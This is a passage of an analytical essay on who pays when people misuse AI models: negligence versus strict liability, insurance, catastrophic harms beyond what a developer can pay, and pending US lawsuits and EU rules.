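A provider's choices also depend on whether it must pay for misuse only when it was careless (negligence) or even when it was careful (strict liability). Suppose its service has a 3% chance each year of enabling a crime that does $10 million of harm. A better monitoring system would cost $50,000 a year and lower the chance to 2%. That reduction prevents an expected $100,000 of harm a year, so the provider should buy the system.

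If victims always sue and win, the provider will buy the system under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the system lowers the provider's expected damages from $300,000 to $200,000, and that $100,000 saving is more than its price. Under negligence, a court would find a provider without the system careless, because the system costs less than the harm it prevents. Buying it therefore frees the provider from the whole $300,000.

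Victims may not sue, however. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that someone whose bank login a thief has stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Other companies may also stand between the developer and the thief. The provider's expected yearly costs, including the price of the system, change as follows:

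| Chance that the victim sues | Strict liability, without the system | Strict liability, with the system | Negligence, without the system | Negligence, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $30,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

Under strict liability, the provider stops buying the system once the chance of a suit falls below 50%. Under negligence, it keeps buying the system until the chance falls below about 17%, because taking care spares it all the damages instead of a third of them. But the victim must prove that the provider was careless. If half of those who sue a careless provider cannot prove it, a 20% chance of a suit becomes a 10% chance of paying damages. That is below 17%, so the provider saves $50,000 by not buying the system.

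Under Bentham's formula for fines, a provider that victims sue in one in five cases should pay $50 million for a $10 million harm. American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but usually only for malicious or reckless conduct.

A provider can also lower its chance of losing a suit by keeping fewer logs, because the victim may need them to prove their case. Liability could therefore discourage the record-keeping that would help prevent the crime. A court could reduce this problem by treating missing logs as evidence of carelessness, but it would then have to decide how to treat customers to whom the provider had promised zero data retention.

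The new system still leaves expected harm of $200,000 a year, which the victims bear under negligence and the provider bears under strict liability. If the service earns $150,000 a year before any of these costs, the provider keeps it running under negligence but closes it under strict liability. Closing it is right if that profit is the service's only benefit, but wrong if honest users also gain $500,000 in value beyond what they pay.

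Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because he thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects them likewise to ask whether an AI company used established safety methods, not whether it should have built the system at all.

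Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence liability, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. For a general chatbot, where those benefits are large, this seems the better argument. Strict liability looks more reasonable for a tool that writes exploits on request, because its honest users are mostly firms that could pay a higher price.

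### The dispute over relying on liability

People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A legislature setting safety rules has to choose an estimate of the danger, and its rules may turn out far too strict or far too lax. Weil, in an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that liability works despite this disagreement, because AI companies pay more when the harm is larger. The companies also know more than a regulator about which precautions would help.

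That argument is only partly convincing, because a company must still choose its precautions before anyone knows how much harm misuse will cause. If its managers believe that misuse is rare, having to pay for it won't worry them much. Liability leaves the company, rather than the legislature, to estimate the harm, and the company has better information but also a reason to be optimistic.

Contributors to LessWrong, an internet forum, have argued that sellers should be held responsible for what their customers do. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, johnswentworth (2023) gives the example of a railway whose steam trains set fire to crops. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it will keep running the trains only if they are worth more than the crops they burn, whereas a ban would stop them even if they were worth more.

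Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, asks who should pay for a school shooting: the killer, the shop that sold the gun or its manufacturer. The killer can't pay for a dozen deaths. A shop that had to pay would screen its customers more carefully or raise its prices to cover the risk, and it would be strictest with the most dangerous goods. By this reasoning, AI users should pay for small harms and AI companies for harms too large for a user to cover. Supporters conclude that a company shouldn't sell something so dangerous unless it knows its customers and insures everyone else against the harm they might do.

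johnswentworth was answering a reader who had called manufacturer liability for misuse "an absurd overreach" that ignores buyers' responsibility for their own choices. Other objections are more practical. A chainsaw maker can add a guard once and prevent thousands of accidents, but criminals adapt to each new safeguard. Potential victims can sometimes protect themselves more cheaply than the AI company can protect them. The South Korean banks, for example, could have installed overdue software updates.

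Ramakrishnan worries that liability could discourage developers from researching their models' dangers. If a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a weapon and finds that it can, it has created evidence for a future plaintiff, so it may be legally safer not to run the test. Society relies on developers to discover such dangers, so Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". He wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks.

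A strong objection to relying on liability for misuse is that it could discourage companies from investigating and documenting misuse. A cautious lawyer would advise against publishing threat reports like those from Anthropic and OpenAI. A court can punish a company for failing to investigate, but the victim would have to show what the company would have found.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from damages claims over their customers' misuse. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteer and meet a high standard of care. Ball's examples of suitable safeguards include monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to jailbreaks, so a certifier could require a provider to monitor use whether or not anyone had sued it.

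He has several complaints about the courts. Judges set few precedents because most suits end in dismissal or settlement. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. About half the money spent on these suits goes to lawyers and other costs, while a federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines without such suits passes on an estimated 85% to them. In the 1980s, unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns struggling to afford or even find insurance.

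The high cost of lawsuits is a good reason to look for better ways of compensating victims, but it matters less for deterrence, because the company pays the full sum whoever receives it. Immunity for certified providers is harder to defend, because the freight company bears the whole loss if the burglar has no money. Immunity also gives the provider less reason to exceed its certifier's standard, an incentive that liability adds to regulation in Shavell's model. Developers might also look for the most lenient certifier, although Ball includes safeguards against that.

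Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, wants federal law to keep the states from setting their own AI liability rules. He fears that different rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers most, and that judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently. Weil replies that strict liability imposes no list of required safeguards that could vary between states. But van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ in their rules on AI misuse, as they have differed on whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings.

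### When the developer cannot pay either

Suppose that someone used a model to help start a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Even if the victims could take the whole company at that price, they would get about 17.5 cents for each dollar lost. They would get much less in practice, because most of the company's value depends on future profits that such a judgment would destroy.

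A safeguard that reduced the chance of this pandemic by one in a million would be worth $10 million to society. It would save Anthropic's shareholders at most $1.75 million in expected liability, because they cannot lose more than the value of their shares. If the safeguard cost $5 million, liability alone would not give the company enough reason to buy it.

A small developer of open-weight models worth $20 million would save $20 in expected liability from the same safeguard. The threat of a lawsuit would have to influence this developer before it releases a model, because it cannot ban users afterwards, but it has very little to lose if it is sued.

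van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit a company's liability for enormous losses because they think it unfair. They recommend safety rules to deal with harms that exceed what a company could pay.

LawAI suggests making developers pay for catastrophic risks indirectly, through punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a user's homemade pathogen does $10 million of harm but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic. The developer imposed an expected loss of $10 billion on the public, an amount it could pay. But the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so a punitive award would probably stay below about $100 million.

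LawAI acknowledges that the method fails for dangers that produce no smaller accident first. A demanding liability regime could also push AI development into countries without one, and courts may struggle to collect money from a developer there.

### What insurers could do

Insurance can weaken a client's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for part of the harm. But an insurer can also charge careless clients more, inspect them or refuse to cover them without certain safeguards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these measures outweigh the weakened incentive. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer.

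Trout expects the largest benefit where market pressure is weak and people tend to underestimate the danger, as with catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than a company's customers. He thinks AI developers fit this description. They are racing for customers, many have overconfident founders, and each bears the full cost of safety research that also helps its rivals. A disaster at one company would also damage the others' reputations.

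Existing policies cover little of this. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so a developer might have no cover if a foreign government used its model to attack a power grid. He estimates that any company can insure at most about $20 billion, one five-hundredth of the $10 trillion loss from the pandemic.

He also asked which developers could pay $20 billion themselves. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for more money. Anthropic's position has since changed, because its share sale alone raised about $81 billion.

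Trout recommends making a few major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would bar "pure captives", which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Developers that paid for one another's disasters would have a reason to inspect one another's safeguards. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, all of them must contribute, which makes about $16 billion available.

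An insurer could charge developers less if they adopt particular controls. If better monitoring halved a 0.1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss, the insurer would save an expected $10 million a year and could use part of that to lower the premium. But nobody knows these chances for AI. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

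For a small open-weight developer with the same risk, a fair premium would be $20 million a year, as much as the whole company is worth. Requiring the developer to buy that insurance would force it to close or move abroad, which is the drawback of compulsory insurance that Shavell warned about. Trout's mandate avoids this by covering only major developers, but the small developers it leaves out are the least able to pay for a disaster or monitor their users.

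### American law

In the United States, a victim of AI misuse can already sue the model's developer for negligence under state law. The victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss. When a criminal used the model, courts must decide whether the criminal's choice to commit the crime breaks the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the loss.

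van der Merwe and colleagues describe the modern trend, which is that someone else's misuse breaks the link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Their example is a company that releases a model without testing its potential for misuse or giving it reasonable safeguards. A criminal then uses it to build a computer worm that he could not have built otherwise. They think it plausible that the company would have to pay. AI companies publish long reports on how criminals might misuse their models, so they can hardly call misuse unforeseeable in general.

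A developer has a better defence if the criminal could easily have done the same thing without its model, because causation is then harder to prove. The South Korean hacker used several companies' models, so a bank that sued one of those companies would have trouble showing that the crime would have failed without that company's model.

Some courts have rejected suits against gun makers even over misuse the companies could foresee, partly because the judges thought this kind of liability would be bad for society. A 2005 federal law now shields gun makers from most suits over crimes involving their products. No similar law protects AI developers. Another law, Section 230, protects online services from liability for what their users post, but it may not apply to a chatbot, which writes its own answers.

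Victims can also accuse a developer of aiding and abetting the crime, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do, according to Bot Mutiny. Aiding and abetting is generally harder to prove than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use services open to everyone. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A chatbot that answers a killer's questions does more for him than a website that hosts his account, but the plaintiffs would usually still have to show that the company helped knowingly.

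Some plaintiffs rely on product liability, which lawyers often describe as strict. Courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. Even when they do, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show more than that the product caused harm. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the American Law Institute's influential 1998 guide for judges made design claims depend on weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. This test is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

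Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would then pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts seldom add to the list of such activities and rarely apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has given up control. The rule would therefore apply more easily to providers of hosted models, which can monitor misuse, than to developers of open-weight models.

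By early December 2026, no American court appeared to have decided whether a developer must pay for a user's deliberate crime, though the question was pending in several. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man who died in the Florida State University shooting argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI from her claim. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband.

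Many other cases are about different harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Many of the states' accusations repeat ones they made against Meta, the owner of Facebook, in a dispute over teenagers and social media.

The closest ruling so far concerned harm to a user. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide and treat parts of its chatbot app as a defective product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's answers were protected speech. Plaintiffs in misuse cases can cite both points, but they must still show that the developer is liable despite the criminal's own decision to commit the crime.

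New state legislation does little to address this problem. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm by itself, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make developers pay when an AI system commits a wrong that its user neither intended nor could have foreseen. The bill would not help the freight company, because the burglar intended the break-in.

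California's law on the most advanced models, also in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws allow fines, but neither gives victims a new right to sue. However, courts often treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignored its own published plan might have more trouble defending a later lawsuit.

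### European law

The European Union has updated its strict liability rules for defective products. The new directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, which could include its logs. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either too difficult to prove.

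A developer remains liable to the victim in full if a defect in its product and a third party's act, such as a crime, together caused the damage. A victim might therefore argue that a model was defective because anyone could get round its safeguards. This argument is untested, and a developer could reply that people are not entitled to expect a general-purpose tool to resist every determined criminal.

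The directive would still not help the freight company, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not money lost to fraud. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the developer of a free hacking tool may owe nothing.

Each country's law still governs negligence claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault led to an AI system's harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree on it.

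The EU relies more on rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from misuse. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to prove that anyone was harmed or who caused the harm, but the fines do not compensate victims.
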